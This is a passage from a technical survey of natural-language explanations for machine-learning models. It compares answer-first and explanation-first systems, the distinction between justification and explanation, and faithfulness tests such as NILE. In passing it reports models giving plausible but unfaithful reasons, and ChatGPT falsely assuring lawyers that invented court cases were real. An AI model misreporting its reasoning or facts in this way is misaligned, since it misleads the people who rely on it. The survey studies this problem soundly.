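For CAGE, Rajani and colleagues trained GPT on the CoS-E explanations with two prompts. In the explanation-first order, which they call "reasoning", the prompt contains the question and the choices and ends with "commonsense says", and GPT completes it with an explanation. In "rationalization", the prompt ends with the answer and "because". For the hamburger question, the first prompt would end "have fun, tasty, or indigestion? commonsense says" and the second "have fun, tasty, or indigestion? have fun because".

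A second model, BERT, then answers the question. It reads the question, the explanation and one choice at a time, and gives each choice a score. CAGE therefore follows the looser formula, *p*(*e*|*x*) · *p*(*y*|*x*,*e*).

On the development set of three-choice questions, BERT alone got 63.8% right. Training it with human explanations but testing it without any raised this to 65.5%. With GPT's "reasoning" explanations in both training and testing, it reached 72.6%. On the test set, this last setup scored 64.7%, compared with 54.8% for the previous best model. The paper gives no test score for BERT alone. Rajani and colleagues also write that rationalization beat the previous best by 6%, but their results tables don't include its accuracy.

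The gain did not carry over to the harder version of the dataset, which has five choices per question. CAGE scored 55.7% there, one point below BERT alone. For many of the questions CAGE got wrong, the explanation contained the correct answer but BERT chose another. For example, GPT wrote that a dresser drawer is the only place to store linens, but BERT did not choose "dresser drawers". Explanations could still affect the result, since accuracy fell from 60% to 30% when the researchers replaced 50 human explanations with misleading ones.

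They also tested whether the two prompts led to different explanations. People on Mechanical Turk saw an explanation without its question and guessed which choice it supported. Their guesses matched the model's answer 42% of the time for both "reasoning" and "rationalization" explanations. With human explanations, their guesses matched the human answer 52% of the time. Random guessing among three choices would give 33%.

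The results were so similar because the explanations themselves were similar. Rajani and colleagues report that the "reasoning" and "rationalization" prompts often produced explanations that were identical or differed only in word order or in which choice they named. For a question about where a man put his food for a long hike, the "reasoning" prompt produced "a backpack is a place to store food and supplies", and the "rationalization" prompt produced "a backpack is used to carry food and supplies". A reader could not tell from the text alone which of these sentences came before the answer.

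### Three arrangements with the same model

Jang and Lukasiewicz compared the orders more directly by training T5 under the same settings as an answer-first system, an explanation-first system of the looser kind, and a joint model. With all the e-SNLI explanations, the three had similar label accuracy (90.81% answer-first, 89.22% explanation-first and 90.91% joint). With only 10% of the explanations, the answer-first system stayed at 90.81%, while the explanation-first system fell to 83.87% and the joint model to 87.65%.

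In an answer-first system, the factor *p*(*y*|*x*) contains no explanation, so the predictor can learn from every labeled pair, including those without explanations. In an explanation-first system, both factors contain *e*, so neither model can learn from pairs without explanations. A joint model can use these pairs if it is trained to. Narang and colleagues left the word "explain" out of the input for such pairs and trained the model to write only the label. With as few as 100 explanations, their largest model's accuracy on e-SNLI stayed roughly constant. Jang and Lukasiewicz argue that the joint model can't use pairs without explanations, but this limitation comes from how they trained it.

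Another difficulty with explanation-first systems is that the predictor learns from human explanations but receives generated ones in use, which are often worse. Jang and Lukasiewicz therefore also trained a predictor on generated explanations. Its accuracy with 10% of the human explanations rose from 83.87% to 90.16%. On the three-choice commonsense questions, with all the explanations, it rose from 55.96% to 65.13%, nearly the same as the answer-first system's 65.05%.

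CAGE had trained BERT on generated explanations too, so this mismatch cannot be why CAGE gained from explanations and T5 did not. Hase and colleagues rebuilt CAGE with T5 and also found no gain in accuracy. The jump from 63.8% to 72.6% may therefore be due more to the particular models that Rajani and colleagues combined than to putting the explanation first.

### Why the order does not settle dependence

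Any joint probability of an answer and an explanation can be split in both directions:

*p*(*y*,*e*|*x*) = *p*(*y*|*x*) · *p*(*e*|*x*,*y*) = *p*(*e*|*x*) · *p*(*y*|*x*,*e*)

An answer-first system and an explanation-first system can therefore produce exactly the same pairs of answers and explanations, equally often. Take a simplified hamburger question with two possible answers and two possible explanations. Let *y*₁ be "have fun" and *y*₂ "tasty", and let *e*₁ be "people enjoy time with friends" and *e*₂ "hamburgers taste good". Suppose that the pairs have these probabilities:

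| | *e*₁: friends | *e*₂: taste | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| *y*₁: have fun | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| *y*₂: tasty | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Total | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

An answer-first system picks "have fun" with probability 0.7. It then writes the sentence about friends with probability 6/7, so it produces the pair with probability 0.7 × 6/7 = 0.6. An explanation-first system writes the sentence about friends with probability 0.7 and then answers "have fun" with probability 6/7, which again gives 0.6. The other three pairs match in the same way. Someone who saw only finished outputs could not tell which system had produced them, however many they collected.

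The systems respond differently if a researcher forces the explanation to be *e*₂, that hamburgers taste good, and changes nothing else. The answer-first system has already produced its answer, so the probability of "have fun" remains 0.7. The explanation-first system computes its answer from the forced explanation, so the probability of "have fun" drops to 0.1/0.3, or 1/3, and "tasty" becomes the most likely answer.

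Forcing an explanation is different from waiting for one to appear. If the researcher collects only the runs in which the answer-first system wrote *e*₂ by itself, "have fun" is also the answer in 1/3 of those. The explanation varies with the answer here because the answer influenced it. A strong match between answers and explanations is therefore not evidence that the explanations affected the answers.

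Putting the explanation first makes such an effect possible but doesn't guarantee it. If the four probabilities were 0.49 and 0.21 in the top row and 0.21 and 0.09 in the bottom row, the totals would be the same as before, but the probability of "have fun" would be 0.7 after either explanation. An explanation-first system with these probabilities would write an explanation that had no effect on its answer. To find out whether this is true of a particular system, researchers have to change its explanations and see what happens to its answers.

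### Four sets of names

Papers can use different names for the same arrangement and similar names for different ones. Rajani and colleagues use "reasoning" and "rationalization" for the two orders. Hase and colleagues use these words only to describe what the explanation generator receives. Under their RE (reasoning) label, it receives the input alone, and under RA (rationalizing), it also receives an answer. In their ST (serial-task) setup, a separate model takes the explanations as input and then answers. In MT (multi-task), one model learns both tasks and never uses its explanations to answer.

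A "rationalizing" system can write explanations before its final answer. ST-RA, for example, first writes one for each candidate answer. In the "reasoning" system MT-RE, the answer cannot depend on the explanation.

Wiegreffe and colleagues connect the letters I, O and R (input, output and rationale) with arrows that point from what a model receives to what it produces. A semicolon separates two steps. Of the four notations, this one shows most clearly what each model receives, although I→OR does not show that the label comes first. The combinations I→O;IO→R and I→O;I→R in the table follow their notation but do not appear in their paper.

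| Arrangement | Camburu and colleagues | Rajani and colleagues | Hase and colleagues | Wiegreffe and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer first, separate explainer | – | Rationalization, or predict-and-then-explain | – | I→O;IO→R |
| Answer first, one shared model | PredictAndExplain | – | MT-RA | I→OR |
| Answer and explanation each from the input alone | – | – | MT-RE | I→O;I→R |
| Explanation first, answer from the explanation alone | ExplainThenPredict | – | – | I→R;R→O |
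| Explanation first, answer from input and explanation | – | Reasoning, or explain-and-then-predict | ST-RE | I→R;IR→O |
| One explanation per candidate, then a choice | – | – | ST-RA | IO→R;IR→O |

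## Is justifying an answer the same as explaining it?

The explainer in an answer-first system writes a text supporting whatever answer it receives. The text may give good reasons for that answer yet be unrelated to how the predictor reached it. Many researchers call such a text a justification and reserve "explanation" for an account of what produced the answer.

Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, takes the distinction from a survey by Biran and Cotton (2017), *Explanation and justification in machine learning*. A justification shows why a decision is good, but need not describe how it was made. An explanation gives information about causes. Miller imagines a program that sorts pictures of insects and spiders. When a user asks why it labeled a picture "spider" and not "beetle", it replies that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six. When the user asks how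 it knows that spiders have eight legs, it replies that almost all the eight-legged animals in its training data had the label "spider". The reply about the training data is a claim about this one program. The reply about the legs would be a good reason for the label even if the program had never counted any legs. In Miller's story it did count them, so that reply both justifies and explains the label.

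The two aims can conflict. Miller points out that if the goal is to make users trust a system, a convincing but less likely explanation may work better than the true cause, although the users themselves want to understand the decision. Zhou and Joachims (2023) study a case in which the group that acts on a model's predictions of reoffending must also explain its decisions, and so has a motive to defend them. They call the resulting explanation a "justification", as opposed to a good-faith picture of the system. Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026) use the word more neutrally, for reasons meant to make a decision acceptable to the person it affects. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) use it for the model as a whole, and whether anyone should use the model for such decisions.

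### Expert systems

Researchers ran into the problem in the 1970s with expert systems, programs that apply rules drawn from the knowledge of human specialists. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) traces this history. MYCIN, a medical program that identified infections and recommended antibiotics, could answer a "why" question by translating its current goal and the rule it was applying into English. These answers were accurate, because the program did apply those rules, but they often didn't tell doctors what they wanted to know. Moore and Swartout later used the phrase "recap as explanation" myth for the belief that replaying a program's steps is enough to explain its answer.

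Under one MYCIN rule, an infection in a patient who lives in California's San Joaquin Valley may be fungal. The program could cite the rule but not the reason for it, because its model of disease did not include the fact that the valley's soil contains a fungus whose spores people breathe in. The developers did not see this as a defect at first, because producing any readable explanation from a record of the program's steps was already hard, and they expected doctors to know such associations. Researchers became concerned about the gap when they tried to extend the rules or teach students with them. Swartout and Clancey both analyzed it in their 1979 dissertations.

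Moore and Swartout cite doctors' ranking of 15 desirable abilities for diagnostic systems. Explaining decisions to doctors came first, and never making an incorrect diagnosis came fourteenth.

Later designers tried different remedies. EES, the successor to Swartout's XPLAIN system, derived both the expert system and its explanations from one description of the experts' knowledge, so a justification could cite the knowledge that had shaped the program. In Wick and Thompson's REX, a second system reconstructed a more understandable argument for the conclusion. The original program need not have followed that argument, so REX resembled a modern predictor with a separate explainer.

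Mueller and colleagues warn that a justification can also deceive. If a developer says that the best physicians in the country supplied a system's knowledge, users may adopt the system without learning its strengths and limits. However, their review uses its terms inconsistently. They write in one passage that the early systems could not justify their inferences, and in another that these systems showed users the justification but not the explanation.

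MYCIN had an accurate record of its steps but lacked the reasons behind them. Neural text generators have the opposite problem, because they write reasons fluently but nobody can simply read off their steps. Mueller and colleagues expected that newer systems might struggle to match even the explanations researchers had found inadequate in the early 1980s.

### Explanations of pictures

The modern names for this distinction come from research on image classifiers. *Generating Visual Explanations* (Hendricks et al., 2016) separates introspection explanations from justification explanations. For a picture of a Western Grebe, a water bird, an introspection explanation might mention that filter 2 in the network has a high activation, while a justification explanation would mention that the bird has red eyes. Hendricks and colleagues built a system that generates justification explanations because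 they thought these were more useful to people who know little about computer vision. They required each sentence to fit the particular picture and to distinguish the species from others. A dictionary definition of the bird may not fit the picture, and an ordinary caption may not distinguish the species.

*Attentive Explanations* (Park, Hendricks and colleagues, 2016) describes a system meant to both justify and explain its answers. The system answers a question about a picture, then writes a reason based on the picture, the question and the answer. Each step has its own attention map, which shows the regions of the picture that the network weighted most. When the system answered that a person was skiing, the map for the answer centered on the skis and legs. The written reason also mentioned the snowy hill, which the map for the reason highlighted. The maps suggest that the system justified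 its answer partly with evidence it had not used to reach it. Attention maps are an imperfect guide to what a network relies on, but a user has some grounds for suspicion when the two maps differ.

The model learned to justify answers from explanations written by people. Annotators received the correct answer and completed a sentence after "because". For example, when the question was whether the people in a picture can arrest someone, the explanation was "they are Vancouver police". In the follow-up, *Multimodal Explanations* (2018), a version trained on general descriptions of pictures did much worse than one trained on these human explanations.

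### Reasons as if a person had acted

*Rationalization* (Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues, 2017) defines AI rationalization as producing an explanation for an agent's behavior "as if a human had performed the behavior", and treats it as translation from the agent's internal state into English. Suppose an agent in an arcade game moves left as a car approaches. A person who made that move would probably say they were avoiding the car, so the explanation generator learns to write this. The explanation is connected to the agent's situation and its move, but the agent may have no aim that corresponds to avoiding cars.

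In *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019), Ehsan and colleagues trained a model on explanations that people had given. They replaced "rationalization" with "rationale generation" to signal that agency lies with the person who interprets the text, not the machine that produced it.

A generator that reasons in a human style can draw on anything people know. In *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) give three reasons it might produce for an animal label, which are that the animal has whiskers, has stripes, or eats meat. A picture would not normally show what the animal eats. They also warn that ordinary language may strengthen people's tendency to think of the model as human.

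*Natural Language Rationales with Full-Stack Visual Reasoning* (Marasović, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2020) adopts Ehsan's definition but leaves out the model's behavior. Its generator, built on the language model GPT-2, receives information about a picture, a question and the *correct* answer. In one example, a man in a restaurant is pointing at another customer, and the correct answer is that he is telling the waitress who ordered the pancakes. The human rationale is that she is delivering food and doesn't know whose order is whose. On questions of this kind, raters judged that about 61% of the best system's rationales supported the answer, compared with 87% of the human ones. These scores measure only justification, because no model had made a prediction for the text to explain.

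Marasović and colleagues recognize that a fluent rationale can persuade people that a model is reliable when it isn't, especially when the predictor and explainer are completely independent. They recommend that future work link the two.

### A wrong answer separates the two

When a model answers correctly, a text that defends the correct answer also defends the model's answer, so it is hard to tell which of the two the text is about. A wrong answer makes this clear, because the model's answer and the correct one then differ.

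Suppose a model answers the hamburger question with "tasty" instead of the correct "have fun", only because it picks the second choice whenever it is unsure.

| Text | Which answer does it support? | Does it explain the model's answer? |
|---|---|---|
| "People meet their friends to have a good time." | "Have fun" | No |
| "Hamburgers taste good." | "Tasty" | No, although it might if the model had relied on the link between hamburgers and taste |
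| "The model picks the second choice when it is unsure." | Neither | Yes |

The sentence about friends would please a rater who knows the correct answer, but it justifies an answer the model did not give. The sentence about taste at least matches the output, but a user who sees only the question, the answer and this sentence cannot tell that the model has a habit of picking the second choice.

*Context-aware Captions from Context-agnostic Supervision* (2017) reuses the bird system of Hendricks and colleagues and distinguishes the two terms by the label that the generator receives. It calls the output an "explanation" if the label is the class that the classifier predicted, and a "justification" if it is the class that the researchers want to argue for. The generator is the same in both cases. Even in the first, it learns only which label the classifier chose, so calling its output an explanation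 overstates what the output shows about the classifier.

Anyone grading explanations also has to choose between the two. Camburu and colleagues' rule that no explanation of a wrong label can be correct is sensible for justifications. But a model can give a wrong answer with a faithful account of the reasoning behind it, as Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Actionable*. A developer who wants to fix the model would value the sentence about the second choice more than the other two.

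### What people put into their explanations

Most trained generators of free-text reasons learn from human-written explanations. Tan (2022), in *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations*, sorts these into three kinds:

- **Evidence** is the part of the input that bears on the label. One task is to check the claim that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997. The evidence consists of a sentence that introduces the album and another that says "It was released on July 1, 1997". Highlights belong here.
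- A **proximal mechanism** supplies some of the steps from the input to the label. In the album example, it would point out that "it" refers to *No Way Out* and that the date tells us when the release happened. Even this leaves things out, such as the fact that 1997 is a year.
- A **procedure** is a rule that someone can follow. To decide whether a text presents two people as married, one can check whether the words "and his wife" stand between their names.

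Tan argues that evidence alone does not explain anything, because it doesn't show how the selected words lead to the label. Training on evidence can teach a model which passages matter to people, and training on proximal mechanisms can teach it part of the argument for a label. Procedures differ from both because a programmer can turn them into working rules. If a system runs the rule about "and his wife", the sentence stating that rule also explains the system's answers, as MYCIN's recaps did. A neural network that has only learned to write the sentence may still identify married couples in some other way.

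Annotators also answer different questions, depending on the instructions. For one collection of film reviews, researchers asked annotators for the most important words that would tell someone to see the film. For another, they asked for all words that reflect the reviewer's sentiment. In both cases, the researchers did not ask how the annotators reached their own judgement.

Based on older work in psychology, Tan doubts that better instructions would get people to describe their own reasoning. Being able to predict something does not mean being able to explain it. Most people know that a car will start when they turn the key, but few can say in detail why. Nisbett and Wilson concluded in 1977 that people's reports on their own mental processes can be highly inaccurate. Norton and colleagues studied admission decisions and found that people can use legitimate information to justify preferences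 that rest on illegitimate factors such as race, so the reasons they give may be true and relevant without having determined the decision.

Even when the reasoning is simple, people skip steps or make mistakes. Tan cites an e-SNLI example in which the premise describes bikers on a stone road with spectators watching, and the hypothesis is that the bikers are on a stone road. The annotator wrote that the spectators imply a bike competition, which is irrelevant to the hypothesis. People can also write explanations for incorrect labels. Tan therefore advises against assuming that human explanations are a reliable standard for training models or grading their output, but accepts that incomplete explanations can be useful.

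### Can a prompted explanation describe the model?

A user can ask a large language model to explain its output, so nobody has to train an explainer. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that the replies are not explanations at all. To reply, the model runs again and produces text one token at a time to suit the request. An account of the mechanism behind the original output would draw on the training data, parameters or activations that led to it. If the model cannot access this information while it writes, Sarkar reasons, its text cannot reflect the mechanism, "accurately or otherwise".

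He finds that the same is true when the user asks for the answer and the explanation in a single prompt. Asking for the explanation may influence the answer, and may even make it better argued, but the explanation still isn't grounded in the mechanism.

Sarkar calls these texts "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they seem to describe. He thinks even "justification" is too generous, since it suggests that the model has reflected on its answer. In his view, the model produces text in the form of a justification. His main example of the harm comes from New York, where lawyers filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. They had tried to verify the cases by asking ChatGPT, which replied that the cases were real and appeared in legal databases.

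The argument shows that a prompted explanation has no special authority, but not that it must be wrong about the model. One weak point is the premise about access. In the transformer networks behind current chatbots, each new token depends on internal vectors for the earlier tokens, including those of the question and the answer. As long as the question and answer remain in the model's context, some products of the original computation are available while it writes the explanation. These may or may not help make the explanation accurate, and the fact that the model is generating more text doesn't settle which. Herrewijnen and colleagues accept Sarkar's argument but conclude more cautiously that genuine introspection is unlikely.

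An explanation can also be accurate without access to the model's internals. Sarkar lists LIME among the proper explanations of mechanism, although LIME uses only a model's inputs and outputs. LIME's scores are based on experiments on that model. A prompted explanation isn't based on such experiments when the model writes it, but similar experiments could confirm or refute some of its claims.

A justification is therefore also an explanation if the reasons it gives made a difference to the answer. Suppose a model rejects a university applicant and cites low grades. A researcher can raise the grades, leave everything else unchanged, and run the model again. If the model now accepts the applicant, the grades mattered. The researcher can also change only the applicant's race. If that reverses the decision too, the justification included a real cause but left out another, much as in the study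 by Norton and colleagues.

This test uses one of the standard accounts of causation that Miller reviews, in which one event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. Changing one reason at a time can miss a real cause when another reason is enough by itself, as with the film review that was both "mediocre" and "bad", so researchers may have to change reasons in combination. Whether a cited reason affected the answer has to be tested, and the result can differ between models, between tasks and between two applicants to the same university.

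An explanation that passes the test still describes the model in terms of reasons, not parameters or activations. For many purposes this is enough. Sarkar himself observes that people rarely mention neurons when they explain what they did, and that their explanations usually serve everyday communication. He also gives the example of a system that writes spreadsheet formulas. Its users mostly need to know what a formula does, and a description of the network would help them little.

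### Justifications as arguments to check

Sarkar still sees a use for prompted explanations in encouraging critical thinking. He suggests a chatbot should first tell the user that it cannot explain its own behavior, then offer arguments for and against its previous answer. Herrewijnen and colleagues build a broader position on this idea, describing the explanations that language models give of their own answers as highly plausible, questionably faithful, yet potentially very *actionable*, meaning they can help people make better-informed decisions and act on them.

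On this view, people should treat the model's reasons as arguments to assess. In medicine, a model could set out the clinical evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to the doctor. Different models could generate arguments for different sides of a question. A language model could also put the output of a method such as LIME into plain words for people without technical training. Herrewijnen and colleagues want safeguards for this last use, including a verification step, because the model may leave things out or add causal claims that the original method did not support.

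There is some evidence that justifications can help. In *Human-Centric Justification of Machine Learning Predictions*, Biran and McKeown (2017) built a system to justify predictions to users without expertise in machine learning. In their experiment, the justifications significantly improved people's ability to tell whether a prediction was accurate. But a good writer can also make a convincing case for a wrong answer. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite two studies from 2026 in which people often found a language model's reasons persuasive even when its answer was wrong. How well people can assess an argument also depends on what they know. For example, technical language may convince a patient even if a doctor would notice faulty reasoning or an invented fact.

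Herrewijnen and colleagues add the condition that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon", and they present actionability as a complement to faithfulness, not a substitute for it. The condition fits awkwardly with their advice to read the model's reasons as arguments, because an argument can be sound regardless of what made the model produce it. If a model cites a blood test in support of a diagnosis, the doctor can look up the result and judge what it implies, whether or not the test influenced the model.

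The condition is much harder to avoid when people act on what the text implies about the model. A rejected applicant who retakes courses because the model cited low grades will waste the effort if the grades played no part. A developer who removes a cited feature won't fix the fault if that feature didn't cause it. Kolarova and Schmude (2025) argue in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* that people who want to contest a decision need more than information about how the model processes its inputs. The applicant, for example, also has to know whether grades are a fair reason for rejection. But objecting to the use of grades will achieve little if the model rejected the applicant for another reason.

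## When the explanation comes first, does the answer depend on it?

If a system computes its answer from an explanation, the explanation should at least affect the answer. The case for this is strongest in select-then-predict systems, where the part that produces the answer receives only the highlighted words. But that part can respond to something other than what the words mean, and systems that write their explanations in sentences can have the same problem.

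### Predicting from the highlight alone

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained their system on beer reviews whose writers had also rated each beer's look, smell and other qualities from 0 to 5 stars. When a reviewer gives a beer five stars for its look, the highlight should be a phrase such as "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". The selector and the predictor learn together by minimizing one cost:

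‖*ŷ* − *y*‖² + λ₁ Σₜ *z*ₜ + λ₂ Σₜ |*z*ₜ − *z*ₜ₋₁|

Here *y* contains the true ratings and *ŷ* the predicted ones, and *z*ₜ is 1 if the selector picks word *t* and 0 otherwise. The squared difference is small when the highlighted words are enough to predict the ratings. The λ₁ term penalizes long highlights, and the λ₂ term penalizes scattered ones. When the best version picked words for appearance, 96% of them came from sentences about appearance, compared with 81% for a system based on attention weights.

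Training both parts together can be unstable. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, trained one version of this system from five random starting points to judge the sentiment of single sentences. Its scores ranged from 0.47 to 0.84, where 1 is perfect. Their own method, FRESH, trains the parts separately:

1. An ordinary classifier learns the task from the full texts.
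2. A scoring method, such as attention weights, ranks the words by their importance to that classifier, and the system keeps only the highest-scoring words or passage.
3. A new classifier learns the task from these snippets alone.

The importance scores may not accurately reflect how the original classifier works, but this does no harm because users get their answers from the new one. FRESH scored 0.94 with 30% of each film review, compared with 0.95 for a classifier given the whole review. It scored 0.68 with 10% of each medical abstract, compared with 0.73 with the full text.

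Jain and colleagues call such explanations faithful "by construction", because the predictor had no other text to use. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, describe this as a guarantee that unselected words contribute nothing to the prediction. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) goes a little further, concluding that the selected words must have been responsible for the classification. The guarantee holds for the predictor but not for the whole system, because the selector reads the full text. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't show why the selector chose a particular snippet.

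### How a highlight can carry the answer

Camburu gives an example of a highlight that leaves out a crucial word. Suppose the selector picks only "very" from reviews that contain "very good", only "not" from reviews that contain "not good", and "good" from other reviews that contain "good". The predictor scores sentiment as 1 for "very", −0.8 for "not" and 0.8 for "good". For "The movie is very good", the highlight is "very" and the score is 1. The predictor never received "good", but the selector would not have picked "very" without it.

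Running the whole system again on its own highlight exposes this. Given only "very", the system finds none of its phrases and returns 0 instead of 1. Camburu applied a stricter check to Lei and colleagues' model, requiring it to select exactly the same words again. The model failed on 15.9% of reviews for appearance, 39.2% for the feel of the beer in the mouth and 72.0% for aroma. These figures probably overstate the problem, since she noticed that the predicted ratings often barely changed when the selection did.

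The highlighted words need not be relevant to the task. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) describes a selector that highlights the first word of a text when the label is 0 and the last word when it is 1. The predictor can then get every label right by checking the position of the highlighted word. This highlight is short and sufficient, but useless as an explanation. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) proves more generally that, in tasks without noise, a selector can encode the label by picking at most one input feature, provided there are at least as many features as labels. Training that penalizes longer selections to keep highlights readable will favor this kind of code.

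Ordinary training can produce such a code without anyone designing it. Suppose every review contains full stops and half the reviews are positive, so full stops are no evidence of sentiment. If the selector happens to highlight a full stop in 80% of the positive reviews and 20% of the negative ones, then a review with a highlighted full stop is positive with probability 0.8. Once the predictor learns to use this, the selector scores better when it highlights full stops in positive reviews, so the pattern grows stronger. Liu and colleagues show a real case where the system highlighted only a full stop in a positive review, though they picked it as an extreme example.

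They also trained a selector solely to keep its highlights short, so it picked about 10% of each review without regard to the label. A predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95% accuracy. A second predictor, trained on full reviews, got only about 58% right when given the same fragments, so they contained little evidence. The first predictor's high accuracy did not carry over well to new reviews, so it had partly memorized its training data.

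Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, looked for signs of such codes in trained systems. They had a separate classifier guess the system's answer from only the pattern of selected and unselected positions, without any words.

| | Film reviews | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% | 25% |
| Lei and colleagues' system | 69% | 41% |
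| FRESH | 54% | 35% |

FRESH's answers were harder to predict from the pattern, which suggests that training the parts separately helps, but they were still partly predictable. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, this doesn't prove that the predictors use the pattern. The link may also have a harmless explanation, for example if reviewers tend to put their complaints at the end.

A highlight can also look sensible and hide the real reason for the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a review that reads "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." The selector has learned to imitate highlights that people made. In the training data, "Iran" is a stronger sign of a negative review than "disappointed", but people would avoid giving "Iran" as a reason. The selector therefore computes a negative label from "Iran" and passes on "disappointed", and the predictor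 answers "negative". This makes the process predict-select-predict, although it looks like select-then-predict. The predictor did use the highlighted word, so the explanation meets the usual standard of faithfulness for highlights, even though replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would reverse the answer.

Researchers have tried to close this loophole during training. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* adds a third network that predicts the label from the words left out, and penalizes the selector when those predictions are accurate. This would push "Iran" into the highlight. Liu and colleagues add a network that searches for meaningless patterns that sway the predictor, then train the predictor not to treat those patterns as evidence for any label.

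Jacovi and Goldberg propose a different order, predict-select-verify. The predictor answers from the full text, the selector picks words to highlight, and the system checks that the predictor gives the same answer from those words alone. The check guarantees that the highlight supports the answer, and the system loses no accuracy. But this gives up the original aim, because the answer no longer depends on the highlight.

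### Reading the label from the form of a sentence

ExplainThenPredict, the e-SNLI system that answers from a written explanation alone, is the free-text counterpart of these systems. Kumar and Talukdar argue that its explanations nevertheless resemble post-hoc ones:

1. The generator learns from explanations that people wrote for the correct label. To write one for a new sentence pair, it must first infer the label.
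2. Explanations of different labels have different forms. Common patterns are "X is a type of Y" for entailment, "not all X are Y" for neutral and "X is not the same as Y" for contradiction.
3. The model that answers can therefore get the label from the form of the explanation.

If they are right, the generator in effect produces the label and the explanation together, and the form of the explanation encodes the label. For the swing pair, "Not all women are mothers" would lead to the answer "neutral", but so would "Not all vehicles are buses." The answer would therefore depend on the explanation's form but not on the reason it gives.

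The argument shows only that this can happen. A generator that writes one word at a time might not determine the label until it is producing the reason, and even one that infers the label first could then describe the real basis for it. But ExplainThenPredict derived many correct labels from faulty explanations, which fits the argument quite well, because an explanation's form could indicate the label even when its content was wrong.

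Kumar and Talukdar also cite evidence that the model contradicts itself. Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019), in *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, tested the version with attention. In one example, the premise was that a guy in a red jacket is snowboarding in midair. For the hypothesis "A guy is outside in the snow", the model predicted entailment and wrote "Snowboarding is done outside." For "The guy is outside", it predicted contradiction and wrote "Snowboarding is not done outside."

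They found such cases by working backwards:

1. They took an explanation from the model and made contradictory versions of it, either by deleting "not" or by moving its content into another label's pattern. "Dog is a type of animal", for instance, becomes "not all dog are animal".
2. A separate network, trained to reconstruct a hypothesis from a premise and an explanation, proposed hypotheses that might lead the model to write one of these versions.
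3. They ran the model on each new hypothesis and checked whether it wrote exactly one of the contradictory sentences.

The search started from the 9,824 test pairs and found 540 distinct pairs of contradictory explanations. In a sample of 100, 82% of the new hypotheses were realistic, which implies an estimated 443 usable cases and a success rate of about 4.5%. The researchers found no contradictions when they read small samples of the model's ordinary explanations, so the problem is probably infrequent in normal use.

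A contradiction between explanations shows that something is wrong. Camburu and colleagues explain that at least one of the explanations may misdescribe the model's decision, or the model may have decided badly and described this accurately. For example, the model could really have treated snowboarding as an outdoor activity in one case and not in the other. Kumar and Talukdar's argument would also account for the false sentence if the generator inferred the wrong label and then filled in the pattern for a contradiction. We can't tell from the outputs alone which of these happened.

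### NILE

Kumar and Talukdar designed NILE to let researchers test whether its answers depend on its explanations. Three copies of the language model GPT-2 each learn from explanations of a different label. Each copy then writes an explanation for every sentence pair, whatever the correct label is. For the swing pair, they might write "A woman with a child is a mother", "Not all women are mothers" and "A woman is not a mother." Since every pair gets all three forms of explanation, the form alone no longer reveals the answer.

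A second model, the explanation processor, then gives each label a score. In the simplest version, called Independent, the score for label *k* is

*l*ₖ = *W* · *F*(*p*, *h*, *t*ₖ)

where *p* is the premise, *h* the hypothesis and *t*ₖ the explanation written for that label. *F* is a language model called RoBERTa with a small added layer, and *W* is a set of learned weights. The label with the highest score becomes the answer. Another version, Aggregate, also collects evidence against each explanation. If the generator for entailment writes "A dog is a cat", this can count in favor of contradiction.

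*F* and *W* are the same for all three labels, so a processor that ignored the explanations would give every label the same score. But Kumar and Talukdar noticed that the processor could use an explanation's form only to identify which label it is scoring, and then predict from the premise and hypothesis whether that label is correct. "Not all women are mothers" would then only indicate that the label being scored is "neutral", and its meaning would not affect the score.

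To prevent this, they trained the processor with mismatched explanations. For a pair labeled neutral, they drew neutral explanations at random from other pairs and trained the processor to score the pair's own explanation higher. Because all these explanations have the same kind of form, the processor has to use their content to tell them apart. The extra training lowered the Independent version's accuracy on the SNLI test set only slightly, from 90.9% to 90.7%. A similar classifier that never received explanations got 91.5%.

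*PINTO* (2022) later trained an answering model with a related aim, using explanations that a prompted language model wrote. Its training adds a term called counterfactual regularization, meant to make the answers follow the explanations more closely. The system was more accurate than its baselines and scored higher on faithfulness.

### Why two tests disagreed

Kumar and Talukdar tested NILE in two ways. In the swap test, they replaced each explanation with a random one written for the same label. In the erasure test, they removed either the explanations or the sentence pair and measured the processor's accuracy with what remained. The table gives the accuracy of each version on the SNLI development set.

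| | Complete input | Swapped explanations | Sentence pair only | Explanations only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, without mismatched training | 91.6% | 88.1% | 33.8% | 69.4% |
| Aggregate, without mismatched training | 91.6% | 89.6% | 33.8% | 74.5% |
| Independent, with mismatched training | 91.3% | 35.3% | 33.8% | 46.1% |
| Aggregate, with mismatched training | 91.2% | 31.6% | 33.8% | 40.7% |

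Without the special training, the Independent version's accuracy fell by only 3.5 points when it received explanations of unrelated sentence pairs, so it must have reached most of its answers without using their content. With the special training, its accuracy on the same test fell to 35.3%, close to guessing.

The erasure test gave the opposite result. All four versions did equally badly without explanations. With explanations alone, the versions without the special training did much better, which would normally suggest that their explanations were more faithful.

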